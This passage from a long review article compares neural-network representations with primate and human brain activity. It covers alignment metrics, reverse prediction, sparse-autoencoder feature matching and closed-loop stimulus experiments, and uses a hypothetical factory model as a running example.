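### How a mapping hides a difference

Suppose two networks describe each picture with two numbers. The first number is positive for animals and negative for vehicles, and the second is positive for brown things and negative for grey ones. Network A gives more weight to the first number, and network B gives more weight to the second.

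| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Brown dog | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Grey wolf | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Brown car | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) |

The similarity of two pictures is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. In network A, the dog and the wolf score 4 − 1 = 3, the dog and the car score −3, and the wolf and the car score −5. The car is therefore the odd one out, as most people would say. In network B, the dog and the car score 3 and the dog and the wolf score −3, so the wolf is the odd one out.

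Without a mapping, only network A agrees with people. But a mapping that doubles B's first number and halves its second turns B's column into A's. The two networks then make the same prediction for every set of pictures, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

Real networks represent each picture with hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the mapping can mix these numbers as well as rescale them. After fitting, several of the 20 models predicted the real human choices almost as well as the noise ceiling allows, and none was significantly better than all the others.

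This explains ties, but in many simulations the wrong model won outright. Avitan and Golan found that a source was harder to identify if the mapping had changed its representation a lot to fit the human choices. This is probably because the source has to relearn those changes from noisy data, while the fitting procedure penalizes large changes. A rival that matched people better from the start needs only small changes. One such rival, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, repeatedly won when other models had generated the data. The number of weights doesn't seem to be the cause, since limiting every model to 500 features didn't help.

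Simpler mappings made the source easier to identify but predicted human choices less well. Flexible mappings capture something real about people. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), whose method Avitan and Golan followed, found that a mapping fitted to odd-one-out choices also improved predictions of two other sets of human similarity judgements. But the human-like arrangement may be in the mapping rather than the network.

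Avitan and Golan warn that their figures apply only to behaviour. A brain recording provides many values per picture instead of one choice among three, so the problem could be milder or worse for brain recordings. Real studies are also harder than the simulation because the true source is a brain, so none of the candidates can be the true source.

One remedy is to choose stimuli for which models make different predictions. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) announces a review of this approach. Researchers have also proposed four stricter comparisons that work with ordinary stimuli.

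### Comparing the model with other brains

An alignment score of 0.6 is hard to judge without knowing how well one person's brain would have scored against another's. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes making that brain-to-brain score the standard for models. The NeuroAI Turing Test keeps Alan Turing's requirement that a machine's behaviour pass for a person's, and adds that its internal activity should pass for a brain's.

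Researchers choose an alignment measure and use it to compare every pair of individuals in a dataset. They then use it to compare the model with each individual, and correct both sets of scores for noise. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets and the model's scores aren't systematically worse. A model of a whole person or animal would also have to match that person's or animal's behaviour.

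Feather and colleagues report that the best models reach about 90% of the brain-to-brain score on a common macaque IT benchmark and on human scans of responses to natural images, with a similar figure for mouse visual cortex. But the best models fall far short in part of the macaque frontal cortex, and one comparison with human scans of responses to sound also shows a clear gap. Feather and colleagues conclude that vision researchers need new benchmarks more than small gains on the old ones.

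A model can pass the test simply because there is too little data for it to fail. Many macaque datasets include only two animals, which gives two brain-to-brain scores (one in each direction) and two scores for the model. Even the worst result, in which the model's scores are the two lowest, would happen by chance one time in six, so a rank test could never find a significant difference. With so few animals, a bad model could fail only on the requirement that its scores not be systematically worse.

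The test therefore needs many individuals who have seen the same material. If all of Stanford's roughly 100 volunteers watched the same films, they would form about 4,950 pairs. The five macaques in the Triple-N dataset of single-neuron recordings form ten pairs.

Researchers can also choose a mapping by comparing brains with each other. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) looked for the strictest kind of mapping that could still convert one individual's responses into another's for the same brain area. In mice, people and simulated networks, these mappings predicted responses accurately and still distinguished different areas. The trade-off that Avitan and Golan found may therefore not be inevitable, although distinguishing brain areas is a different task from distinguishing AI models.

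### Comparing patterns across brain regions

Very different models can tie even when other brains are the standard. *Only Brains Align with Brains* compared 47 vision models with the BOLD Moments scans of ten people watching short video clips. In most regions, several models were statistically tied with the best one. The top models' linear prediction scores matched or beat the typical score between two brains. A network's activity has an advantage over brain scans because, like TRIBE v2's predictions, it contains no measurement noise.

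To break these ties, the researchers compared each model's scores across brain regions. Activity in one person's V1 might predict another person's V1 well, V2 a little less well and a face area poorly. A network layer that works like V1 should show the same decline. If the layer predicts all three regions equally well, it contains the information in V1 but also a lot that V1 lacks.

They calculated this pattern of scores over 19 visual regions and correlated each model's pattern with the brain's. The brain patterns were consistent from person to person, and in six regions they resembled the brain's physical wiring (mapped in 1,065 other people) more than chance would explain.

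No model matched the brain patterns as well as people matched one another. The V-JEPA 2 family of video models had the highest alignment scores overall, but its patterns were a poor match for most regions. V-JEPA 2 also provides the video features for TRIBE v2, which are evidently good for predicting brain activity, but that doesn't make V-JEPA 2 a good model of how any one region works.

This comparison needs recordings of many regions in several people who saw the same clips, so fMRI suits it best. The electrode arrays used for TVSD cover only V1, V4 and IT, and three scores are too few to make a distinctive pattern. Mixed signals from adjacent regions could make them look more alike than they are, so the smaller voxels of a 7-tesla scanner should help. Even without mixing, 19 regions provide fewer than 19 independent scores, because many of them are neighbours.

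### Predicting the network from the brain

An encoding model predicts brain activity from a network's activity. Suppose a brain area carries signals A and B, while a network carries A, B, C and D. The model can give C and D a weight of zero and still predict the brain area's activity perfectly. A model that instead predicts the network from the brain area can predict the units that carry A or B, but not those that carry C or D.

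*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) tested how well network units predict neurons in macaque IT and how well those neurons predict the units. Networks that explained about half the variance in the neurons' responses often contained many units that couldn't be predicted from the neurons. Between two monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions. The monkeys viewed 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object. The study also used 300 drawings, outlines and other unusual versions of the same objects, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026).

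The mismatch affects behaviour. Using data from 288 IT recording sites, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) compared the tenth of network units most closely related to the neurons with the tenth least related. The closely related units better predicted which objects people and monkeys found easy or hard to tell apart. The less closely related units may hold information that people don't use, perhaps including the fine detail that lets an attacker make a network mistake a panda for a gibbon.

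A unit that recordings from IT can't predict may still have a counterpart in the brain. The neurons that carry signal C may lie between the electrodes or in another area. The comparison between monkeys only partly rules this out, because small samples from both animals could miss the same rare signals. High-density probes would help, because recording more neurons raises the chance of including some that carry C.

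In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) tried to raise the reverse score through training. They ranked the dimensions of a network layer by how much the layer's activity varies along each. In many networks, the variance of the i-th dimension is roughly proportional to i^(−α), so a larger α means that fewer dimensions account for most of the variance. They added a loss term that pushed α towards a chosen value, and trained the networks on ImageNet photographs without brain data.

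On the 168 IT recordings from the 2015 benchmark, the variance explained in the reverse direction rose from 12% to 29%. A combined score, which penalizes a difference between the two directions, rose from about 20% to 31%. Its formula is

2FR / (F + R)

where F is the forward score and R the reverse score. Working backwards from these rounded figures, the forward score must have fallen from roughly 60% to 33%. That is a high price, although Kostousov and colleagues call the reduction modest.

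The network's activity also spread over fewer dimensions, and this alone could make it easier to predict. In the extreme, a network that encoded only whether an object was alive might be almost perfectly predictable from IT yet almost useless. A high reverse score is therefore good evidence of a match only if the forward score is also high.

RSA gives the same result in both directions, so it can't show which system has signals the other lacks. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the computational neuroscientist Alex Williams recommends reporting several measures, because measures of prediction and geometry test different things.

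Yiqing Bo and colleagues compared eight measures in CCN's *Representational Alignment* (2025), a set of conference abstracts. Measures of overall geometry, such as centered kernel alignment, tracked differences in models' behaviour better than linear prediction did. This gives engineers who want to know whether a model will act differently a reason not to rely on linear prediction alone.

### Checking which parts of the response a model recovers

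A single accuracy figure can also hide which parts of a brain response a model predicts well. Suppose 90% of the variance in a region comes from all its voxels rising and falling together, as they might with the contrast of a picture. The other 10% comes from some voxels rising while others fall, depending on whether the edges are vertical or horizontal. One model predicts the shared changes perfectly and the rest not at all. Another explains 90% of the variance in each part. Both explain 90% of the total variance, but the first predicts none of the response to edge orientation.

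Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, developed a way to see this difference, which they call a recovery profile. They used fMRI from the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, who had all seen the same 515 pictures at least three times. The analysis covered early and intermediate visual areas, from V1 to V4:

1. They split each person's repeated responses into two halves at random and predicted one half from the other. Dimensions of the response that were predictable in split after split became the reference, with more weight for the most consistent ones.
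2. They predicted the same person's responses from another person's brain, or from a network.
3. They measured how much of each reference dimension lay within the range of patterns that these predictions could produce. A value of 1 means all of it, and 0 means none.

On average, three dimensions accounted for 89% of the reference weight. Another person's brain recovered 0.96 of the leading dimension and a weighted average of 0.87 across the top ten.

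Nakamura and colleagues then compared trained networks with copies that had random weights. In 29 comparisons, the trained and untrained versions of the same design predicted the brain almost equally well, with an average difference in accuracy of 0.002. But the trained versions recovered more of the reference dimensions, by 0.149 on average. When two human brains predicted a third equally well, their recovery differed by less than 0.035 in nine cases out of ten. Recovery differed by more than 0.035 in favor of the trained network in 21 of the 29 comparisons, and in favor of the untrained network in two.

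An untrained network can score well in early visual areas such as V1 because random filters still preserve where the light and dark parts of a picture are, and a fitted mapping can use that information to predict neural responses. A good prediction score in V1 is therefore weak evidence that training has made a network brain-like.

The profile shows whether a dimension is within reach of the predictions, but not whether the predictions along it are accurate. Nakamura and colleagues also don't say what the dimensions represent, which would take comparisons of individual features. They haven't tested the higher areas where a concept such as injury would be.

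The method needs repeated responses to the same stimuli, so TVSD's repeated test images would suit it well, but recordings of people playing games would not. Scanners with less measurement noise would also help reveal the weaker dimensions, where models that look equal are likely to differ.

### Do brains and networks converge?

These comparisons keep showing gaps between networks and brains that are smaller or absent between two brains. Researchers disagree about whether the gaps will close as AI improves.

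The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that capable systems converge on the same representations because they are all modelling the same reality. Any remaining differences would then be errors or signs of unfinished learning.

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, argue that many of the differences are useful adaptations. "Umwelt" means the world as a particular organism perceives it. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't, but they don't see red, because bees and people need different information. Bosch and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI, where the training data, the design and the objective determine what is worth representing. A network trained to recognize dog breeds will pick out different features from one trained to find tumours.

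Differences between representations follow regular patterns, which is evidence that they aren't only noise. Learning to read can create a new specialized region in the brain, and people represent familiar faces differently from unfamiliar ones. Image classifiers tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape.

Human influence on training data may explain why so many networks resemble one another and the human brain. Most vision models learn from photographs that people took of places where people live, and many learn categories that people named. Researchers may have found one cluster of human-like systems and mistaken it for a universal solution.

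Those who see convergence can reply that models with very different designs have similar representations, and that similarities exist even between language models and vision models. A simple explanation is that all these models represent the same reality. Dan Yamins's argument that hard problems have few solutions also supports convergence. On this view, weak models rely on texture, but stronger ones will not.

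The two sides partly agree. Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal, such as those of solid obstacles, which animals have to detect whether they use echoes, whiskers or eyes. They doubt that such cases are common, and they think shared needs explain them better than a single best model of the world does.

According to *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, which tested reverse prediction, larger networks and networks optimized for a single task predicted the brain better, but the brain predicted them less well. Training on several behaviourally meaningful tasks improved prediction in both directions. This fits the Umwelt view that a network becomes more human-like when it is trained on more human-like tasks.

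Someone who expects convergence could answer that the extra units in a larger network represent true facts about the world that macaque IT leaves out. But if AI systems converge on reality instead of on people, that is bad for alignment, because the most capable systems may represent more and more that no human brain does.

Bosch and colleagues propose training networks with much more varied data, designs and objectives to find out when their representations stop resembling people's. If a network trained on echolocation still organized objects much as people do, universality would look far more plausible. Existing comparisons can't settle this because nearly all the networks in them were trained under human-like conditions.

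If capable systems converge on human concepts, the factory model should develop a pattern for injury as it improves. If tasks shape concepts instead, a model trained only to keep production moving might represent an injured worker mainly as a delay, and its designers would have to train it on tasks in which the injury itself matters.

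## Matching individual features in networks and brains

An AI model used in a factory might represent an injured worker as an injury, as a delay or as both. The operator can't tell which from an alignment score for a whole layer, because the score compares thousands of units at once. Some researchers therefore break activity into separate features, such as "face" or "emotion", and compare networks with brains one feature at a time.

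### Two features in two units

Suppose two networks both encode whether a picture contains an injury and whether it contains a ladder. Network A has one unit for each feature. In network B, the first unit computes injury minus ladder and the second computes injury plus ladder.

| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Injury only | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Ladder only | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
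| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Every distance between two pictures is 1.41 times as large in B as in A, so RSA based on these distances gives a perfect score. A linear mapping does too. But if injuries and ladders occur independently and equally often, no unit in B correlates above 0.71 with a unit in A, a mismatch that neither score reflects.

Whole-population scores can also hide a match. Many researchers think networks represent more features than they have units, an arrangement called superposition. Three features can't each have their own unit in a two-unit network, so they have to overlap. This works if the features are sparse, meaning only a few are present at a time, because those few can then usually be identified from the units' activity.

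Two networks may represent the same features but mix them into their units differently. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) proved that scores from RSA, centered kernel alignment and linear regression then depend on the mixing as well as the features. If two networks each mix the same n features at random into m units, their RSA score is roughly m/(m + n). With 1,000 features in 100 units, that is 0.09, even though the networks represent the same features. By the same reasoning, two networks with 500 units each that share only half of their 1,000 features would score about 0.17. The pair with less in common would look almost twice as similar, and Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations.

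### Do networks and brains prefer the same axes?

Random mixing is the worst case, and scores will fall much less if networks tend to mix features in similar ways. Checking whether they do requires a measure that, unlike RSA, is sensitive to individual units.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed one. Soft matching pairs the units of two networks so that the average correlation between partners is as high as possible. If the networks differ in size, a unit can divide its weight among several partners:

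s = max Σ P_ij r_ij

Here r_ij is the correlation between unit i in one network and unit j in the other, and P_ij is the weight on that pair. Each unit in a network of N units has a weight of 1/N, all of which must be distributed among units in the other network. Networks A and B score 0.71.

Requiring all the weight to be used prevents large networks from matching everything. Suppose network X has three units, network Y has three unrelated ones, and network Z has copies of all six. If each unit in X and Y were matched to the most similar unit in Z, both networks would match Z perfectly despite having nothing in common with each other. Soft matching gives each of them a score of 0.5 with Z.

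Khosla and Williams trained pairs of image classifiers and gradually rotated the activity of one network in each pair, much as B is a rotated version of A. The soft matching score fell steadily as they did so, whereas rotation would make no systematic difference if the axes were arbitrary. The score fell for networks that started from different random weights, had different designs or were trained on different pictures. One likely reason is that networks apply some operations to each unit separately, such as setting negative values to zero, which makes some axes more useful than others.

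They also compared four vision models with brain scans of four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD). Linear prediction ranked the models similarly in the ventral, dorsal and lateral streams, the last of which handles motion and social information. All four models had been trained to recognize objects, and soft matching showed that they fitted the ventral stream best. It also showed that convolutional networks fitted this stream better than transformers did.

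There is also evidence that brains have preferred axes. Liu and colleagues note that edge-detecting neurons in V1 and face-selective cells are strikingly similar across individuals and species. A 2024 study by Khosla and others found voxels with similar tuning in different people. However, a shared axis need not correspond to a single feature, since two systems could encode the same mixture of features along it.

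### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity x as a longer list of features f, and then to reconstruct x from f:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line is the encoder, in which ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second is the decoder. Each column of W_d is the direction in the layer's activity that stands for one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training minimizes

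‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes the total activity of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. (Another version, TopK, has no such penalty and keeps only the k most active features.) In one typical case, the autoencoder turns 1,600 units into 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active at a time.

Network B shows how the penalty helps. Suppose every direction in the dictionary has length 1. To reconstruct (1, 1), the pattern for an injury alone, the autoencoder could use one feature pointing in that direction, with an activity of 1.41, or a separate feature for each unit, with a total activity of 2. The penalty is lower for the single feature, which represents injury.

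The preference reverses for a picture with both an injury and a ladder, because representing the pattern (0, 2) takes an activity of 2 from a single feature for the second unit, but a total of 2.83 from the injury and ladder features. The autoencoder therefore recovers the original features only if injuries and ladders usually appear in different pictures. With a large dictionary, it might also learn a third feature, for injuries involving ladders.

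### Uncovering hidden matches in vision

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) tested whether autoencoders can reveal matches that are hidden when units mix several features. They trained pairs of small networks to represent 64 artificial features with 8, 16 or 32 units. When both networks in a pair had learned the same features, each network mixed those features differently, and almost no unit had a counterpart in the other network with a correlation above 0.5.

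Comparing autoencoder features instead of units sharply raised the soft matching score for the networks with 16 and 32 units. It lowered the score for those with 8, perhaps because the two smallest networks had learned different features. Results were also mixed for full-sized image classifiers, where the score rose in deep layers but fell in a middle layer of ResNet50. The autoencoder may have added more error in that layer than it removed.

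Longon and colleagues then used the features to predict activity in the high-level ventral stream of people in NSD. In one volunteer, the prediction score rose by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer, and three others showed a similar pattern. The autoencoders were never trained on brain data, so they could not have fit its noise.

These gains are good evidence that the features are useful for prediction, but weaker evidence of superposition, because an autoencoder also adds a nonlinear step and many more inputs to the mapping. Longon and colleagues controlled for the extra inputs by using autoencoders with random weights, but they acknowledge that a trained autoencoder might build new features instead of separating existing ones.

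In *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) broke down the brain's activity as well. They approximated a table of NSD responses, with a row for each picture and a column for each voxel, as the product of two smaller tables. One gives the response of 20 components to each picture, and the other gives each component's weight in each voxel. Neither can contain negative numbers. Because the method starts from random values, they ran it 50 times and kept the components that recurred across both runs and people.

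The method found components in the ventral stream for faces, scenes, bodies, food and text without being given these categories in advance. The components' responses correlated with people's ratings of how prominent each category was in a picture, from 0.44 for text to 0.80 for faces. The lateral stream had components for group interactions and hand actions, among others.

To compare brains with networks, Marvi and colleagues checked whether the same pairs of pictures most strongly activated a single component in both. They called this sparse component alignment. For AlexNet, it gave a very different picture from the usual measures:

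| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| RSA | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| Sparse component alignment | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

Linear prediction scored highest in the dorsal stream, which guides action, even though AlexNet was trained only to label objects. With sparse component alignment, the dorsal and lateral scores fell almost to those of an untrained network. But when Marvi and colleagues paired components one to one, they found only modest similarity in every stream. AlexNet seems to group pictures somewhat as the ventral stream does, but its components don't closely match the ventral stream's.

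### Language features in the brain

Language models are a more promising place to look for concepts such as injury. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used 7-tesla fMRI data from eight people who each heard 200 sentences three times. They ran the same sentences through Gemma 2, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, and used an autoencoder to turn its activity into about 32,000 features. For each voxel, they selected a few features, fitted a mapping from those features to the voxel's response, and tested it on other sentences. They also included surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the words are.

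About 18 features per voxel predicted responses nearly as well as the model's full activity did, and much better than features from mismatched sentences. Some voxels responded mainly to how hard a sentence was to process, and surprisal alone predicted their responses. In voxels that preferred abstract sentences, the mapping used a feature for emotions and relationships in 144 of 160 cases and gave a negative weight to a feature for scenery in 156.

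This consistency is less impressive than it looks, because Lepori and colleagues chose the 160 voxels for their shared response pattern, and everyone heard the same 200 sentences. Any feature that happened to follow that pattern would have appeared in all eight brains.

Their search for unknown types of voxel is better evidence. Among voxels that neither difficulty nor abstractness explained, they found 32 that responded to content about people. They then searched 1,490 other voxels for the same combination of ten features, without using location. In the five people with enough matches, 80% of the matching voxels were in an area linked to thinking about other people's minds. Of the voxels that the ten features predicted well in a different combination, only 23% were in that area.

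In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used earlier brain research to predict which of five language regions would respond to each of five kinds of meaning. They then tested features from the language model GPT-2 XL on fMRI from eight people listening to stories. Six of the seven significant pairings of region and meaning were among the ten they had predicted, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. However, the paper later lists eight pairings, all of them predicted, so the count needs checking.

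Features concerned with meaning reached a correlation of 0.285, compared with 0.198 for a random set of the same size and 0.304 for all features together. Selecting features for meaning clearly helped, but the random set still reached about two-thirds of the score for all features.

### When a matched feature misleads

With so many features, some will match a voxel by luck. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assigned each voxel the most similar feature from a vision model, with similarities of up to 0.76. Such a maximum is hard to interpret alone. If 32,000 unrelated features had random values for 200 sentences, the best one would typically correlate at about 0.29 with any given voxel. The chosen feature therefore needs to be tested on new stimuli.

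A feature that really matches brain activity can still have the wrong label. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, or by asking a language model to do so. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4, and human annotators changed 11% of its "semantic" labels. In the study by Lepori and colleagues, one of the two features that most often predicted language regions tracked the number of tokens, the pieces a model divides text into. It was active only on the first token, so its average over a sentence was lower when the sentence had more tokens. All the sentences had the same number of words, but rare words split into more tokens, so the feature was probably an indirect measure of word rarity.

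The dictionary is also partly arbitrary. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. One might have a single feature for injuries, while another divides them into falls, burns and cuts. An operator could train several autoencoders and trust only the features that recur, though a recurring feature could still be a mixture.

Lepori and colleagues found that the 128 most general features, 0.4% of the dictionary, contributed most to predicting activity in the language regions. This could mean that brains and language models share a broad organization. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that it could also result from using fMRI, because voxels blur fine distinctions more than broad ones.

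### What single neurons would add

Recordings of single neurons could distinguish between these explanations. The preference for general features comes from the scanner if neurons within one voxel respond to different specific features, and from the brain if most of them respond to the same broad features. Neurons also provide natural axes for soft matching, whereas the edges of a voxel depend on where the scanner's grid falls.

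Researchers could also train an autoencoder on the neurons themselves. Longon and colleagues say there is too little voxel data to train one reliably. Recording enough neurons may be less of a problem. In theory, the number of neurons needed to recover k active features out of n possible ones is roughly proportional to k ln(n/k). With 20 active features out of 10,000, this is about 124, so a few hundred neurons might be enough if there were no noise and every neuron mixed many features. If each neuron responded to only one or two features, researchers would have to record far more neurons to find any particular feature. In either case, they would need thousands of varied stimuli to learn the dictionary, too many for the few minutes available during surgery.

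### Looking for injury inside the factory model

Matching individual model features to brain activity would give the operator a shortlist of features to test. Researchers could record brain activity while people read reports of injuries and similar reports without them, then look for features that predict the difference. They would need to exclude features that predict activity in almost every brain network. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) does this by ranking each feature by how much better it matches one network than it typically matches six others. The operator could then check the best candidates on new reports and switch each one off to see whether the model's plans change.

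Labelled reports alone could also produce a shortlist, so a brain match would be most useful for choosing between candidates that fit the labels equally well but differ on other cases, such as a near miss or a worker who hides an injury.

Current matches between network features and brain activity are too coarse to distinguish harm to people from other kinds of failure. In the study by Lepori and colleagues, one feature that often predicted brain activity responds to destruction, failure and error. The texts that activate it include a "slow-moving train-wreck that would do economic damage". If a model used in a factory had only this feature, it might react the same way to a crushed hand and a late delivery.

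## Testing models by intervening in brains

The operator can switch off a candidate injury feature and see whether the factory model's plans change. Recording from a brain doesn't allow this kind of test. Suppose an area becomes more active when people read reports of injuries. It may be responding to surprise instead, if those reports are also more surprising than other texts. Even if the area does respond to injury, its activity may not affect what the readers decide.

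Researchers can find out what causes brain activity by using a model to design new stimuli and checking whether the brain responds as predicted. They have to change the activity directly, usually with an electric current, to find out what effects it has.

### Altering pictures to control neurons

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried to control neurons in macaque IT using only pictures. Each experiment took two days:

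1. On the first day, they recorded from about ten sites in IT while a monkey viewed at least 10,000 photographs, twice each.
2. Overnight, they fitted a mapping from an adversarially trained image classifier to those sites.
3. They used the fitted model to make small changes to new photographs. A program adjusted the pixels to raise the predicted response of a target site, with a penalty for disturbing the others.
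4. On the second day, they showed the original and altered photographs about 40 times each and compared the responses with the predictions.

In a full closed loop, researchers would then refit the model to the new responses and repeat the process.

Gaziv and colleagues measured the changes in units of σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to ordinary photographs. A site's normal range spans about 4σ. In one set of tests, the altered pictures raised the responses of three target sites by 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ, with little effect on their neighbours. One site, which picked up signals from several neurons, normally recorded 54 to 294 spikes a second but averaged 514 with the altered pictures.

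They also tried to produce chosen patterns across ten sites. The typical shift towards the target pattern was 2.7σ, with a side effect of about 1σ along each of the nine other independent directions. Together, these nine side effects come to about 3σ, so the unwanted change was roughly as large as the intended one. But it differed from picture to picture and partly cancelled out on average.

The model had predicted stronger and cleaner control. To find out why, Gaziv and colleagues replaced the monkey with units taken from the classifier itself. This made the classifier exactly the right model, so only the mapping could be wrong. The ratio of intended to unwanted change was still five times lower than predicted. Poor control therefore doesn't prove that a network has the wrong representation.

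Most of the altered photographs looked almost identical to the originals. This complicates the plan to make AI more robust by copying IT, since IT neurons can respond strongly to changes that people barely notice. Later brain areas may ignore those responses, but the experiment didn't test what the monkeys perceived.

### Sentences that drive or suppress the language network

The same approach works in people without surgery. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) scanned five people with fMRI as they read 1,000 six-word sentences. They fitted a mapping from GPT-2 XL to the average response of the left-hemisphere language network. Its predictions correlated with held-out responses at 0.38, against a noise ceiling of 0.56.

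They then used the model to search 1.8 million sentences for 250 that should produce a strong response and 250 that should produce a weak one. "Turin loves me not, nor will" was in the first group, and "We were sitting on the couch" was in the second. In three new people, the first group raised the response by 85.7% compared with ordinary sentences, and the second lowered it by 97.5%.

Those sentences appeared in random order. When Tuckute and colleagues instead grouped sentences of the same kind together and scanned four more people, the changes were 12.9% and 56.6%. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size.

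Much of the effect may come from how odd the sentences were. Among the ordinary sentences, the network responded more to those that were surprising, ungrammatical or implausible, with a correlation of about 0.3 for each. Sentences picked for surprisal alone might have worked nearly as well, and testing some would show how much the brain-fitted model adds. That model also predicted only one number per sentence, the network's average response, so the experiment can't show whether a model represents injury as people do.

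More recent work has moved beyond language and vision. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) generated pictures to raise or lower activity in the amygdala, a deep structure involved in emotion. They used encoding models of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, then scanned six new people. Pictures designed to raise activity, mostly of expressive faces, did so compared with neutral photographs, but those designed to lower it, mostly of buildings and vehicles, had no significant effect. Neither set worked better than the best ordinary photographs the researchers had found with the same kind of model.

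Experiments on macaque V4 gave a similar result. In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2023), generated pictures drove neurons to about 2.5 times their average response, and pictures chosen from a bank of 500,000 drove them to about 2.4 times. Searching a large collection may often be enough, and it avoids unnatural pictures on which a model's predictions are less reliable. Gaziv and colleagues pushed neurons beyond their normal range, but they measured that range with only about 50 photographs.

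EEG would make closed-loop experiments much cheaper. *MindPilot* (2026) used EEG signals to guide an image generator towards a chosen brain response, and reported progress towards it in simulations and a human experiment. However, different pictures can produce similar EEG signals, so matching the target signal doesn't guarantee that the person's brain represents the intended thing.

### Equal predictions, unequal control

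Because shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs, a model that relies on texture can accurately predict the activity of a neuron that responds to shape. Generated pictures can expose the mistake, since a picture with the right texture but the wrong shape won't excite the neuron.

Wang (2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*) describes a test of this kind on five macaques. The researchers recorded responses to about 1,000 photographs and fitted encoding models using ten pretrained networks. For each model, they altered ten starting pictures to produce 11 target levels of activity, from below a neuron's usual range to above it. They showed the altered pictures to the monkeys the next day.

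All the networks except AlexNet predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well, but they differed greatly in how well they controlled the neurons. Adversarially trained networks did best, with correlations between intended and actual responses above 0.8 for some recording channels. The pictures made with these networks emphasized shapes, while those from the other networks emphasized textures. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, likewise report that accurate prediction does not ensure control.

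This is strong evidence that prediction scores can miss real differences between models, and a good reason to include control in tests of alignment. Prince, Lo and colleagues (2025) proposed comparing models this way because alignment scores were levelling off. But adversarial training also tends to make it easier to generate clean pictures from a network, which could account for part of its advantage. Researchers could check this by testing how well each model predicts the responses to the other models' pictures.

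### Choosing stimuli that separate models

Researchers can also compare models without controlling neurons, by finding stimuli for which the models make different predictions. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) generated pictures that two networks classified differently and compared their classifications with people's. At least one network must be wrong about each picture, so each person's answer is evidence against at least one of them. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) extended the method to sets of stimuli for which models predict different patterns of similarity, and tested it on people's judgements of faces.

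A simple calculation shows how much data this can save. Suppose two models predict responses that differ by d, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If one of the models is right and the noise follows a bell curve, each presentation adds an average of

d²/2

to the natural logarithm of the odds in its favour. Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of about 3. If the predictions differ by 0.1 on ordinary pictures, that takes about 600 presentations. On pictures where they differ by 1, it takes six.

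The operator could use this method to choose between two candidate features, one that tracks harm to people and another that tracks failure in general. Both would respond to a report of a crushed hand, so scanning people as they read it would do little to distinguish the features. A report of a late delivery, or of a successful theft that left a guard hurt, would separate them. However, the method can only rank the available candidates, so one will rank higher even if neither matches how people represent injury.

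Well-chosen stimuli can also make a better training set. In *High-contrast “gaudy” images improve the training of deep neural network models*, Cowley and Pillow proposed pushing the pixel values of photographs to their extremes, because recording time is too short to collect as much data as networks normally need. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) combined closed-loop recording with repeated training to build a model of macaque V4, then compressed it to one five-thousandth of its size with little loss of accuracy.

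Their 2023 version explained about 60% of the explainable variance, compared with about 40% for standard networks. Four improvements contributed to that gain: a more flexible mapping, more recording sessions, averaging over many networks, and training on gaudy and adaptively chosen pictures, which worked better than training on random ones.

### Stimulating the visual cortex

Well-chosen pictures can show what makes a neuron fire, but not whether the rest of the brain uses its activity. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) tested this by passing small currents through electrodes in the IT cortex of two macaques. They used a model to predict which currents would change what the monkeys chose.

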